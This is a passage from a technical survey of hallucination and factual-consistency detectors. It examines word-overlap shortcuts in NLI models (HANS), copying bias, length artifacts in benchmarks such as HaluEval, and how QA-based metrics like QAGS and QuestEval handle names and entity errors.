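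A detector that had learned these habits would score a claim lower for containing "never" or "nobody", regardless of the source. Using a language model to write the training data doesn't remove this risk. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 had apparently reproduced the human habits more consistently. MiniCheck's synthetic data is less vulnerable because it includes the same claim with both labels.

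### HANS: the same words, a different meaning

Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so testing for it requires a different design. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It targets three rules of thumb that a model might have learned. The table gives an example where each one fails.

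| Rule of thumb | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: anything built from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: any unbroken stretch of the premise follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: any complete clause or phrase of the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

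For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible.

They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then state of the art. All four predicted entailment almost every time, so they were nearly perfect where the rules of thumb worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules failed (chance was 50%). BERT did better on some types of sentence, correctly rejecting 49% of pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned", and 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but it scored 0% when only the subject and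 object were swapped.

The test was also hard for crowd workers, who got 76% right, though linguists got 97%. Unlike the models, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%).

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the models. Among MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples, they counted 2,158 where the lexical overlap rule gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly by learning another shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the models did very well on HANS in general, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall (84.4%, against 84.1% before). Some of this gain probably came from memorising templates, since BERT got no entailed passive sentences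 right when the researchers left them out of the added data.

A summariser can easily make the kind of errors found in HANS. A sentence that reverses who sued whom may use only words from the source, and a detector that relies on word overlap, as BERT does, would label it as supported.

### What newer models and better data changed

RoBERTa, the model inside AlignScore, did better, with the large version scoring 89.6% on MNLI and 76.6% on HANS in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023). In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best result on the lexical overlap part of HANS was 98.9%, so the best models rarely got swapped subjects and objects wrong. The best results were only 70.3% for subsequences and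 71.2% for constituents.

Better training data helped more than size. WANLI is an NLI dataset for which GPT-3 wrote the examples and people reviewed them. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model that Gupta and colleagues trained on it stayed accurate on all three parts of HANS, even though its accuracy on WANLI's own test set was only 78.3%. In the original *WANLI* (2022) experiments, a model trained on WANLI also beat models trained on equally large selections from MNLI on every test set in the comparison. However, training on WANLI alone lowered the score on MNLI's own development set by about ten points, perhaps partly because the model didn't learn shortcuts that work on MNLI.

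*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a cruder test, which deletes all the nouns from NLI examples and leaves many pairs without enough information to determine the label. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa still kept 72% of its lead over guessing, while GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Not all of this is shortcut use, because verbs and negations can be enough to determine some labels. But on ANLI, for which crowd workers wrote examples to fool existing models, all four kept only 23% to 26%. Performance without nouns therefore seems to depend heavily on the dataset. The ANLI result is in MiniCheck's favour, because three fifths of its training examples come from that dataset.

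People who use NLI models as graders still guard against word overlap. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), a paper on extracting evidence from fact-checking articles, scores sentences that a model has rewritten to stand alone. The score combines entailment with a penalty for word overlap, because a copy of the original sentence could otherwise score highly.

### Low overlap counts against a claim

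HANS covers only complete word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) examined the full range in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, sorted SNLI examples by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and measured accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs. RoBERTa's results were as follows.

| Word overlap | Entailed pairs labelled correctly | Non-entailed pairs labelled correctly |
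|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0%, under 20% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The failure that HANS exposed is severe but mostly limited to pairs in which the premise contains all of the hypothesis's words. When some of those words are missing, RoBERTa correctly rejects most non-entailed pairs. When there is little overlap, however, it wrongly rejects almost a third of entailed pairs, and BERT wrongly rejects 45%.

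For detectors, bias at low word overlap may matter more. Summaries rarely consist only of source words in a misleading order, but good summarisers often paraphrase, and a detector that treats low overlap as a sign of hallucination would penalise them for it.

Difficulty explains some of the pattern. In one of the entailed pairs, the first sentence describes young people playing poker at a table, and the second describes youthful human beings gathered around a flat surface for a card game. To recognise the entailment, a model has to know that poker is a card game. The non-entailed pairs at this end are often easy, such as a woman holding a bird and a woman beating eggs. Even a model without any bias would do worse on the entailed pairs than on the non-entailed ones.

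Rajaee and colleagues also investigated where the overlap bias comes from. BERT did not favour either label before it was trained on NLI examples. A few training examples were enough to bias it towards entailment, and balancing those examples for overlap partly prevented this. Debiasing methods helped when overlap was full but had almost no effect when it was low.

### Do detectors track copying?

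Studies of detectors measure copying in several ways. Ordinary word overlap, which some papers call coverage, ignores word order. ROUGE-2 precision is the share of a text's neighbouring word pairs that also occur in the source. Density is the average length of the copied stretch that each word belongs to, counting zero for words that aren't in the source. If the copied stretches have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and the text has n words, then

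density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / n

For the report of Phyllis Schlafly's death at 92, the measures come out like this:

| Text | Word pairs also in the source | Density | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 92. | 5 of 7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 87. | 4 of 7 | 2.1 | No |
| Phyllis Schlafly was 92 when she passed away in Missouri. | 2 of 9 | 0.9 | Yes |

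On both measures, the false sentence looks better than the true paraphrase.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared density with two detectors that were then among the best. FactCC is a classifier trained on the synthetic dataset of the same name. DAE checks each grammatical link between two words of the summary against the source. Density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. Both detectors' scores also correlated more closely with density than with the human ratings. The detectors often misranked newer summarisers, which can be faithful without copying much.

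A correlation between a detector's scores and copying doesn't prove that the detector relies on copying, because copied text is more faithful on average. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) showed this with headlines. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much the human-written headline copied from the article, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a text-generating model, on each group. The model trained on the least copied headlines took 50% of its words from the article, and annotators rated its output faithful in 72% of their judgments. For the model trained on the most copied headlines, these figures were 87% and 89%. A perfect detector would therefore give higher scores to the model that copied more.

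Headlines that copy more from the article tend to be more faithful, but not always. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues used the human labels to pick, from the four models' headlines, a faithful one that copied as little as possible. The chosen headlines were 98% faithful and took 64% of their words from the article. Headlines from BART trained on all the data were 83% faithful and took 76% of their words from the article. To test whether a new summariser is really more faithful, they propose comparing it with an ordinary one that copies the same amount.

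The finding by Durmus and colleagues is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose faithfulness is the only thing that connects a detector's scores to density. Then, if the relationships are roughly linear,

r(detector, density) = r(detector, faithfulness) × r(faithfulness, density)

Neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so the detector can't correlate more strongly with density than with faithfulness. If both correlations were 0.4, the detector and density should correlate at only 0.16. FactCC and DAE correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings of faithfulness, so something other than faithfulness must connect them to density. Human ratings are noisy, which lowers their correlation with any detector. But noise could explain the whole result only if density correlated more strongly with true faithfulness than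 the ratings do, which is hard to believe.

Another way to deal with the confusion is to look only at copied text. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries made entirely of sentences or clauses copied from news articles. Four annotators found problems in 30.3% of them. Most were pronouns without a clear referent or sentences cut off from their context. Only about 5% of the summaries contained something that the article did not support. One of these read as if more than 200 climbers had died to clean up the rubbish on Mount Everest, when they had died trying to climb it.

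On these summaries, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the human count of problems, and DAE's 0.05, where 1 would be perfect detection. FactCC judges one sentence at a time and DAE one grammatical link at a time, while errors in lifted text arise between sentences or clauses, so both might have missed these errors even if they ignored overlap. The low correlations therefore don't establish that such detectors rely almost entirely on differences in copying, which are absent here.

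### Errors at each level of overlap

All the evidence so far about detectors themselves concerns old ones, but Godbole and Jia tested five recent detectors, including GPT-4 Turbo and a MiniCheck model. They sorted claims into bins by ROUGE-2 precision and looked at the supported and unsupported claims in each bin separately. The detectors missed more of the unsupported claims when overlap was high and rejected more of the supported claims when it was low. The researchers concluded that the detectors are biased against heavily paraphrased text.

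This design compares unsupported claims only with other unsupported claims, and supported claims only with supported ones, so the results aren't skewed by copied text being faithful more often. But it doesn't control for difficulty. An unsupported claim with high overlap is often a source sentence with one wrong detail, while one with low overlap may be entirely invented. Supported claims with low overlap tend to take more inference to verify. A careful human reader might also make more mistakes in the bins where detectors do, though probably fewer than the detectors. To separate the effect of overlap from that of difficulty, researchers have to reword a claim without changing its meaning, as the experiments on rewording do.

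*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) reports two errors by FActScore, a metric that breaks a text into separate facts and checks each of them. In one case, the generated text reported an increase where the source, a drug study, reported a decrease. The text repeated the source's numbers and received a perfect score of 1.00. In the other, the generated text correctly reported that a value in a trial rose from 2.77 to 5.76, but expressed the direction only through the two numbers, and it scored 0.00. Both cases come from a sample of 30 trial records and don't show how often such errors occur.

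### A classifier that sees only surface features

Word overlap is one surface feature among several, and a detector could use them in combination. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for this with a classifier that never reads the text. It is a small neural network whose only inputs are six surface features, word overlap among them. They trained it to predict human labels on one set of summaries and then applied it to another. Its predictions divided the second set into three groups:

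- **Easy** summaries are those that the network classified correctly.
- **Medium** summaries are those that it got wrong with low confidence, in the bottom 20%.
- **Hard** summaries are those that it got wrong with more confidence than that. Here the surface features point the wrong way, as they might for a near-copy with one false number or a free but accurate paraphrase.

Ramprasad and Wallace then calculated each detector's AUROC within each group. Every detector did best on the easy summaries. SummaC-Conv and the QA-based metric QuestEval did much worse on the medium and hard ones. AlignScore, MiniCheck and a ChatGPT judge kept most of their performance on the medium summaries but also did poorly on the hard ones.

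The drop on hard summaries may be partly due to wrong human labels, which are concentrated there. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries have the wrong label, and that the network is right about the truth 80% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 190 of the correctly labelled summaries and 40 of the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled summaries then make up 17% of the medium and hard groups together, but only 1.3% of the easy group (10 of 770), so even a perfect detector would score lower outside the easy group.

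Label errors can't explain why some detectors fell further than others, though, since all of them were tested against the same labels. The contrast on the medium summaries is therefore more useful. It suggests that AlignScore and MiniCheck respond to something beyond surface features that SummaC-Conv and QuestEval mostly miss, but it doesn't show how much surface features still influence the newer detectors.

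### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

A benchmark can hide or even reward the use of shortcuts if its supported and unsupported texts differ in form. The best-known example is HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct texts for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. ChatGPT wrote the plausible but wrong answers that are paired with the correct ones. In the question-answering part, the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

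In the blog post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) advised against using HaluEval at all. On its question-answering part, labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is 93.3% accurate, while GPT-3.5, given the material to judge, was 62.6% accurate.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of check into a standard audit. The audit computes six features from the answer alone: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied the vocabulary is. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then uses these features to predict which answers are wrong. It reached an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval's questions and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark. Length alone gave only 0.710 on MedHallu, so style mattered too.

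Such flaws spread when benchmarks reuse each other's examples. HaluBench, a newer collection for testing hallucination detectors, has 14,900 test examples, and 10,000 of them come from HaluEval with their original labels. On these, a classifier given the six features, but not the question or the source, reached an AUC of 0.971.

The same audit is somewhat reassuring about the data behind current detectors. ANLI, which MiniCheck uses, and VitaminC, on which SummaC's default NLI model was trained, both leaked less than MNLI (AUC 0.641) and SNLI (0.591). But the audit covers only these six features, and overlap with the source isn't one of them.

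In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to overlap more with the source than correct answers do. When they treated a high score on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, as a sign of hallucination rather than correctness, they got an AUROC of 0.817 on the question-answering part, slightly better than an NLI model's 0.795.

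Much of this is probably due to length again. ROUGE-L as they used it is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer found in the source and the share of the source found in the answer, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. If the source has 60 words, a correct two-word answer copied from it has shares of 100% and 3.3% and scores 0.06. A wrong 11-word answer with six matching words has shares of 55% and 10% and scores 0.17, almost three times as high, although nearly half of its words are missing from the source.

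A detector that favours text copied from the source could thus score poorly on HaluEval and well on a benchmark of news summaries. A detector trained on HaluEval could learn to treat brief answers as true. Neither result would be strong evidence of whether the detector compares the claim with the source.

Constructed errors seem to be the main source of these shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines detectors that use a model's internal activity, unlike those covered here, but its check on the benchmarks applies to both kinds. A baseline given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98 on four collections where the test supplies ready-made correct and wrong answers. On two others, where a model answers freely, it scored about 0.50, which is chance. HaluBench was one of those two, which is consistent with the audit by Namjoo and colleagues if the shortcuts come from the ready-made answers.

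Even free-form answers can contain clues. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucinated responses tend to be longer and to vary more in length, and simple length statistics often matched or beat more complicated detection methods. A language model labelled the answers in that analysis, so some of the effect could come from a bias against long answers in that model. If the effect is real, length, like word overlap, carries some information about hallucination, so a benchmark can't easily show whether a detector uses anything else.

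### Small edits to correct answers

If word overlap misleads detectors, errors made by changing a few words of a correct answer should be the hardest to catch. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured overlap in PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about the reports companies file with US regulators. They defined it as the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. In the original benchmark, the median overlap was 0.34 for hallucinated answers and 0.55 for faithful ones.

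A cutoff between those values would still make many mistakes, because the faithful answers fall into two clusters. A quarter score above 0.91 and are close to quotations. Another quarter score below 0.15, lower than at least three quarters of the hallucinated answers. These are mostly loose paraphrases, and a detector based on overlap would reject them.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model write new errors of nine types, and a separate check confirmed which ones were real hallucinations. Answers with a wrong number or name stayed closest to the correct answer, with an average overlap of 0.58 to 0.60. Overlap here is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both texts combined. At that level, two answers with equally many different words share about three quarters of them. Across all nine types, the average overlap with the source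 was 0.27 for hallucinated answers and 0.32 for faithful ones. The gap had shrunk from 0.21 to 0.05, so overlap was nearly useless for telling the two apart.

Faujdar and Kadvani tested older overlap measures on HaluEval's summaries, where the errors are small changes inside long, otherwise faithful text. The measures scored close to chance, with ROUGE-L at 0.563. Their NLI model at first did no better, at 0.567, but it was given only the first 800 characters of each source, and half of the documents have more than 3,400. The same model reached 0.683 when they compared every summary sentence with every chunk of the source, as SummaC does. Part of the NLI model's initial failure was therefore due to truncation, not overlap.

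The LLM judge that Chen and colleagues tested reversed the expected pattern. It missed 6.8% of the wrong numbers and 17.6% of the wrong names, but 38.2% of the errors in reasoning. In seven of the nine categories, it was more likely to miss wrong answers that differed more from the correct answer or the source. High overlap evidently doesn't always make errors harder for a capable judge to detect, and such a judge may spot a changed figure more easily than a bad argument in new words.

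The improved version of the judge caught 98.9% of the wrong numbers, but its instructions were to compare each answer with both the source and the correct answer, and a detector in everyday use has only the source.

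## Question-answering metrics and entity mentions

In everyday use, no reference answer is available, so QA-based metrics generate questions from the text and look for the answers in the source. They compare many pairs of short phrases, often names, instead of two long texts. The score therefore depends on which phrases the metric turns into questions and how it compares two forms of the same name.

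### From a summary to a score

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, an early and fairly simple metric of this kind. One of their examples is an article about an attack in London. Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall on a Friday with a large knife, and a bystander sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. In the machine-written summary, Faisal Khan attacks people in a Cambridge University building on Friday afternoon with a knife and a fire extinguisher. QAGS scores it as follows:

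1. A standard language-processing tool marks the names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "Faisal Khan". These are the candidate answers.
2. For each candidate, a model writes questions that the candidate should answer, such as "What is the attacker's name?"
3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions, and questions that a question-answering model can't answer.
4. The question-answering model answers the remaining questions twice, once from the article and once from the summary.
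5. The program compares each pair of answers by token F1. If the answers have a and b words and share s of them, then F1 = 2s/(a + b).
6. The average over all questions is the score.

Wang and colleagues print four of the questions with both answers. The F1 values below leave out articles such as "a".

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
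| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

The average is 0.375. This low score is correct, but the wrong name gets half credit because the two men share a surname.

QAGS normally uses 20 questions. With 10, its correlation with human ratings of news summaries fell from 0.55 to 0.41. The question-answering model was also a large source of noise. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand, the model had answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% from the much shorter summary. Their model was a version of BERT, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes.

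### QuestEval generates questions in both directions

QuestEval (2021) and QAFactEval (2022) are later metrics of the same kind. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes their shared core, which is the same as in QAGS: extract key phrases from the summary, generate questions about them, answer the questions from the source, and compare the answers. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, as some of its developers explain in Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), *Data-QuestEval*. It again compares answers by token F1.

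The questions from the summary give a precision score, which measures how much of the summary the source confirms. The questions from the source give a recall score, which measures how much of the source the summary covers. QuestEval also weights questions by importance, so omitting a trivial detail lowers the score less than omitting an important one.

Recall is useful for judging whether a summary is informative, but it has nothing to do with factual consistency, since a correct one-sentence summary of a long article will have low recall. *MQAG* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested questions from the source and questions from the summary separately. Scores based on source questions agreed less well with human ratings on every dataset, and combining the two kinds of question brought a small gain in only two settings.

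Low recall can also hide the effect of a correction on a combined score. If a summary has a recall of 0.3 and correcting a name raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9, the harmonic mean, which Manakul and colleagues use for their own combined score, rises only from 0.44 to 0.45. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports that QuestEval's scores barely respond to factual corrections, which this effect may partly explain. Conversely, including more names and details from the source can raise a summary's recall even if its errors remain.

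### Comparing two forms of a name

Token F1 measures how many words two answers share, and different forms of a name may share none.

| Answer from the source | Answer from the text | Compatible? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phyllis Schlafly | Schlafly | Yes | 0.67 |
| Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | No | 0.50 |
| Los Angeles | LA | Yes | 0.00 |
| emergency responders | paramedics | Yes | 0.00 |
| six separate catacombs | ancient Egypt | Yes | 0.00 |

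The last row comes from an article about mummified birds, and both answers correctly identify where archaeologists found them. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions and found that in 8% of cases both answers were right but worded too differently for F1 to match them. Exact match is stricter because it gives no credit for partial overlap. Using it instead of F1 lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.46 on one news dataset, but made almost no difference on another.

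Token F1 works better when a summary copies more of its wording from the text it is compared with. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, labelled pairs of answers by hand and tested whether automatic methods could tell which pairs meant the same. Token F1 classified 91% of 200 pairs correctly when they came from FEQA, a metric that, like QAGS, checks a summary against its article. It classified 79.5% correctly on another 200 pairs, from a metric that compares the same kind of summaries with ones written by people, where always choosing the more common label got 78.5%. LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are, scored about 88% on both sets.

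Deutsch and Roth attribute the difference to copying. The summarisers took most of their wording from the articles, so answers with the same meaning usually had the same words, while people worded the same facts differently. A summariser that paraphrases as people do would therefore score lower on token F1 even if it made no errors.

However, replacing token F1 with LERC, which compares answers better, didn't improve FEQA's final score. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.18 with LERC and 0.20 with token F1. This is weak evidence against better comparisons, because they have little to correct when summaries copy so heavily.

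They helped more in dialogue, where replies are less likely to repeat the source's words. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) compares answers with an NLI model. To compare "Los Angeles" and "LA" as answers to where the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed, it uses the question followed by "Los Angeles" as the premise and the question followed by "LA" as the hypothesis. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If the model outputs neutral, the metric uses token F1 instead.

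They tested this on 600 replies from two chatbots that draw on Wikipedia. They labelled half of the replies consistent with the source and half inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.5, the NLI step raised the share of consistent replies that passed from 55% to 68%, but lowered the share of inconsistent replies that the metric caught from 91% to 87%. Balanced accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Recognising more forms of the same answer helped overall here, but it makes the comparison subject to the weaknesses of NLI models.

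Other metrics avoid comparing free-form answers. MQAG generates multiple-choice questions with four options, and a model assigns probabilities to the options using first the source and then the summary. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the lower the score. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has a language model generate yes-or-no questions from the summary and answer them from either text. These answers don't vary in wording, but the names are now in the questions, so the model still has to match "LA" in the question to "Los Angeles" in the source.

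### Added names and contaminated questions

A QA-based metric averages over questions, so adding a phrase to a sentence can change the score. Take the false claim "Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 87" from the earlier example, where the source gives her age as 92. Suppose the metric generates one question each for the name, the place and the age, and answers them all correctly. The score is 2/3, or 0.67. Adding that she was "a leading conservative" and died "at her home", both of which the source confirms, raises the score to 4/5, or 0.80, even though the age is still wrong. A detector that averages over sentences would still have only one sentence to score, though the model's score for that sentence might change.

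An alias has the opposite effect. If the text adds a correct nickname that the source doesn't use, token F1 may score the new question 0 and lower the average.

Adding a name to a summary can dilute an error even when the number of questions is fixed. When a summary has few names, QAGS reaches its total of 20 questions by including several with the same answer, often in slightly different words. If the questions are spread evenly, two names get about ten each. Adding a third name reduces this to about seven, so an error in either of the first two has less effect on the score.

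In practice, questions also contain material from the rest of the sentence, including its errors, although these examples assume that each question tests only its own answer. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an article about a man who died during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles but not that it killed him, and an inquest was due to open the following week. According to the summary, he died of measles, the inquest had already opened, and doctors couldn't establish how he caught the disease.

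Q² generates five questions for this summary and gives it a score of 1/5. The question "Who died of measles?", with the expected answer "a man", fails because it assumes the wrong cause of death, even though the man did die. Another question asks what has opened into the death of a man who died of measles. It passes because the answer "an inquest" matches, even though the question contains two of the summary's errors. Q² can therefore mark a correct answer as wrong because of an error in the question, and can also miss errors in the question when the answer matches.

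Cattan and colleagues instead break the summary into twelve small question-answer pairs, each linking one event to one participant or circumstance. "Who died? A man" passes and "How someone died? From measles" fails, and the summary scores 7/12 overall. They compared the resulting scores with human preferences between two summaries of the same article. On 37 pairs of summaries, the correlation was 0.73, against 0.20 for the older type of question. On 16 pairs of biographies, however, the older type reached 0.81 and the new one 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contaminated questions may do less harm in biographies, which contain many plain statements such as "Roselyn Sanchez is an actress".

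Ryo Kamoi and colleagues had identified this problem in 2023. According to Cattan and colleagues, Kamoi's team showed that QA-based metrics are poor at locating errors, mainly because the questions repeat errors from the summary. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* adds that simple baselines can locate errors better, although the metrics score whole summaries effectively. A developer who wants to highlight the wrong name for a reader shouldn't rely on the failed questions to find it.

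### Four kinds of entity mention

Names matter to every kind of detector because they are easy to find and swapping one can make a text false. A text's entities are the people, places and things it mentions. The simplest check is entity overlap, the share of the text's names that also occur in the source.

The example below uses an article from Wang and colleagues about a rugby match. In shortened form, it reports that Leeds beat Castleford, that Leeds were about to lose Kevin Sinfield to retirement, and that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The last column assumes that the question-answering model makes no mistakes and that the metric compares answers by token F1.

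| Mention | Claim | Supported? | Names found in the source | QA-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Joel Moon scored his first try of the season as Leeds beat Castleford. | Yes | 3 of 3 | Passes |
| Name absent from the source | **Liam Carter** scored his first try of the season as Leeds beat Castleford. | No | 2 of 3 | Catches the error |
| Wrong name that occurs in the source | **Kevin Sinfield** scored his first try of the season as Leeds beat Castleford. | No | 3 of 3 | Catches the error |
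| Right names in the wrong relation | Joel Moon scored his first try of the season as **Castleford beat Leeds**. | No | 3 of 3 | Catches the error |
| Alias for the right name | Joel Moon scored his first try of the season as **the Rhinos** beat Castleford. | Yes | 2 of 3 | Rejects a correct name |

Entity overlap catches only one of the three errors, and the harmless alias scores as badly as the invented player. A perfect question-answering model would catch all three errors, but a real one may miss the reversed result, because when asked who beat Leeds, it may pick the only other team in the sentence. That would be the same weakness that HANS exposed in NLI models.

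The claim with the alias counts as supported under the definition of entailment that Cattan and colleagues follow, even though the article never says that Leeds are the Rhinos. The definition lets readers combine common knowledge with the source, provided that the knowledge alone isn't enough to establish the claim. Here, readers who know the nickname still need the article to find out who won.

Their annotators worked in an order that suits these cases. They first marked whether the source mentioned or implied each person, place or thing, and if it didn't, they rejected everything said about it without further checking. They then checked the relations between the rest. A program could follow the same two steps, but the first needs more than string matching, which would discard the aliases.

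### Planted name errors

Gabriel and colleagues planted errors in 500 reference summaries from each of three collections. They replaced some names with others of the same type from the source article, such as one country with another. To introduce names absent from the article, they drew replacements from the whole collection. They also swapped pronouns. In a separate set, they made errors that don't involve entities, such as negating a verb or replacing an adjective with its opposite.

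FEQA responded strongly to the first group and hardly at all to the second:

| Collection | Type of error | No errors | Up to one | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence BBC summaries | Names and pronouns | 27.9 | 23.2 | 20.1 | 15.8 |
| One-sentence BBC summaries | Other | 27.9 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | Names and pronouns | 55.4 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 29.6 |
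| Dialogue summaries | Other | 55.4 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 52.3 |

The program couldn't always find enough words to change, so at the highest level the BBC summaries had on average 1.61 entity errors or 1.28 of the other kind. Dividing the drop in score by these numbers gives 7.5 points per entity error and 1.4 per other error. The difference is probably due to the choice of answers. If these are mostly names and noun phrases, a changed verb can appear only in a question, where it may not affect the answer.

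Success on planted errors didn't carry over to real ones. On 250 machine-written BBC summaries and 250 dialogue summaries, FEQA's scores had correlations of 0.04 and −0.03 with the degree of inconsistency, where a good metric would have a clearly negative correlation. A metric that generates questions from the source did slightly better, at −0.12 and −0.14, and Gabriel and colleagues concluded that this approach was more robust. Manakul and colleagues found the opposite. Their later comparison is better evidence because it kept the rest of the metric the same, and the correlations reported by Gabriel and colleagues are all weak.

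The 889 pairs of news summaries in *BUMP* are more natural because people wrote the errors. For 693 of the pairs, annotators were told which type of error to write. "Entity" here means any subject or object, including amounts and ordinary nouns. Guessing would rank 50% of the pairs correctly.

ROUGE-2 precision, which measures only word overlap, ranked 86% of the pairs correctly when the error involved material absent from the article, but only 66% when the wrong entity occurred in the article. QAFactEval ranked 90% and 91% correctly, respectively. This fits the analysis of the four cases, since word overlap mostly detects words that are missing from the source, while comparing answers can also detect a name from the source that is used in the wrong place.

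Verb errors were harder to detect. When the wrong verb came from the article, QAFactEval ranked 79% of pairs correctly, QuestEval 69%, SummaC 61% and ROUGE-2 52%. SummaC scored only 47% on pronouns and other references with the wrong antecedent, perhaps because it judges each summary sentence separately and the antecedent is often in another sentence.

These metrics did worse on AUROC, which also compares scores across articles. On the same 693 pairs, QAFactEval scored 71.5, QuestEval 62.0 and SummaC 55.9. QAFactEval had the highest AUROC of the twelve metrics, but if used as a filter it would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

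Random name swaps may also make detectors look better than they are. In one summary about a couple who love the 1960s, an annotator replaced "Claire Nugent" with "Tim Horton", and 11 of the 12 metrics scored the original higher. Another annotator, free to choose any error, replaced the couple's record player with a black-and-white television, and only four metrics scored the original higher. The television fits the decade, and a language model's mistakes are probably similarly plausible.

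### Evidence on newer detectors

All the detectors in these controlled tests date from 2022 or earlier. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how swapping names, substituting aliases or varying how common a name is affects AlignScore, MiniCheck or their successors. The available evidence is less direct.

The only example for AlignScore is the misspelling "Mari Louze", which barely lowered the score. This suggests that AlignScore has some tolerance for variant spellings, but may also accept a different person with a similar name.

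Cattan and colleagues tested MiniCheck and other models on their small question-answer pairs, each about one relation. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 70% on news summaries, 78% on biographies and 76% on search engines' answers, compared with 76%, 82% and 79% for GPT-4o. MiniCheck is therefore fairly good at checking who did what, even in a format it wasn't trained on, but the test doesn't separate wrong names from other errors.

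In the same experiments, the balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, fell by 3 to 6 points when it received the pairs as statements ("John ate something") instead of questions with answers ("Who ate something? John"). A smaller model had rewritten the pairs and may have introduced errors, so the change in format may not explain the whole drop.

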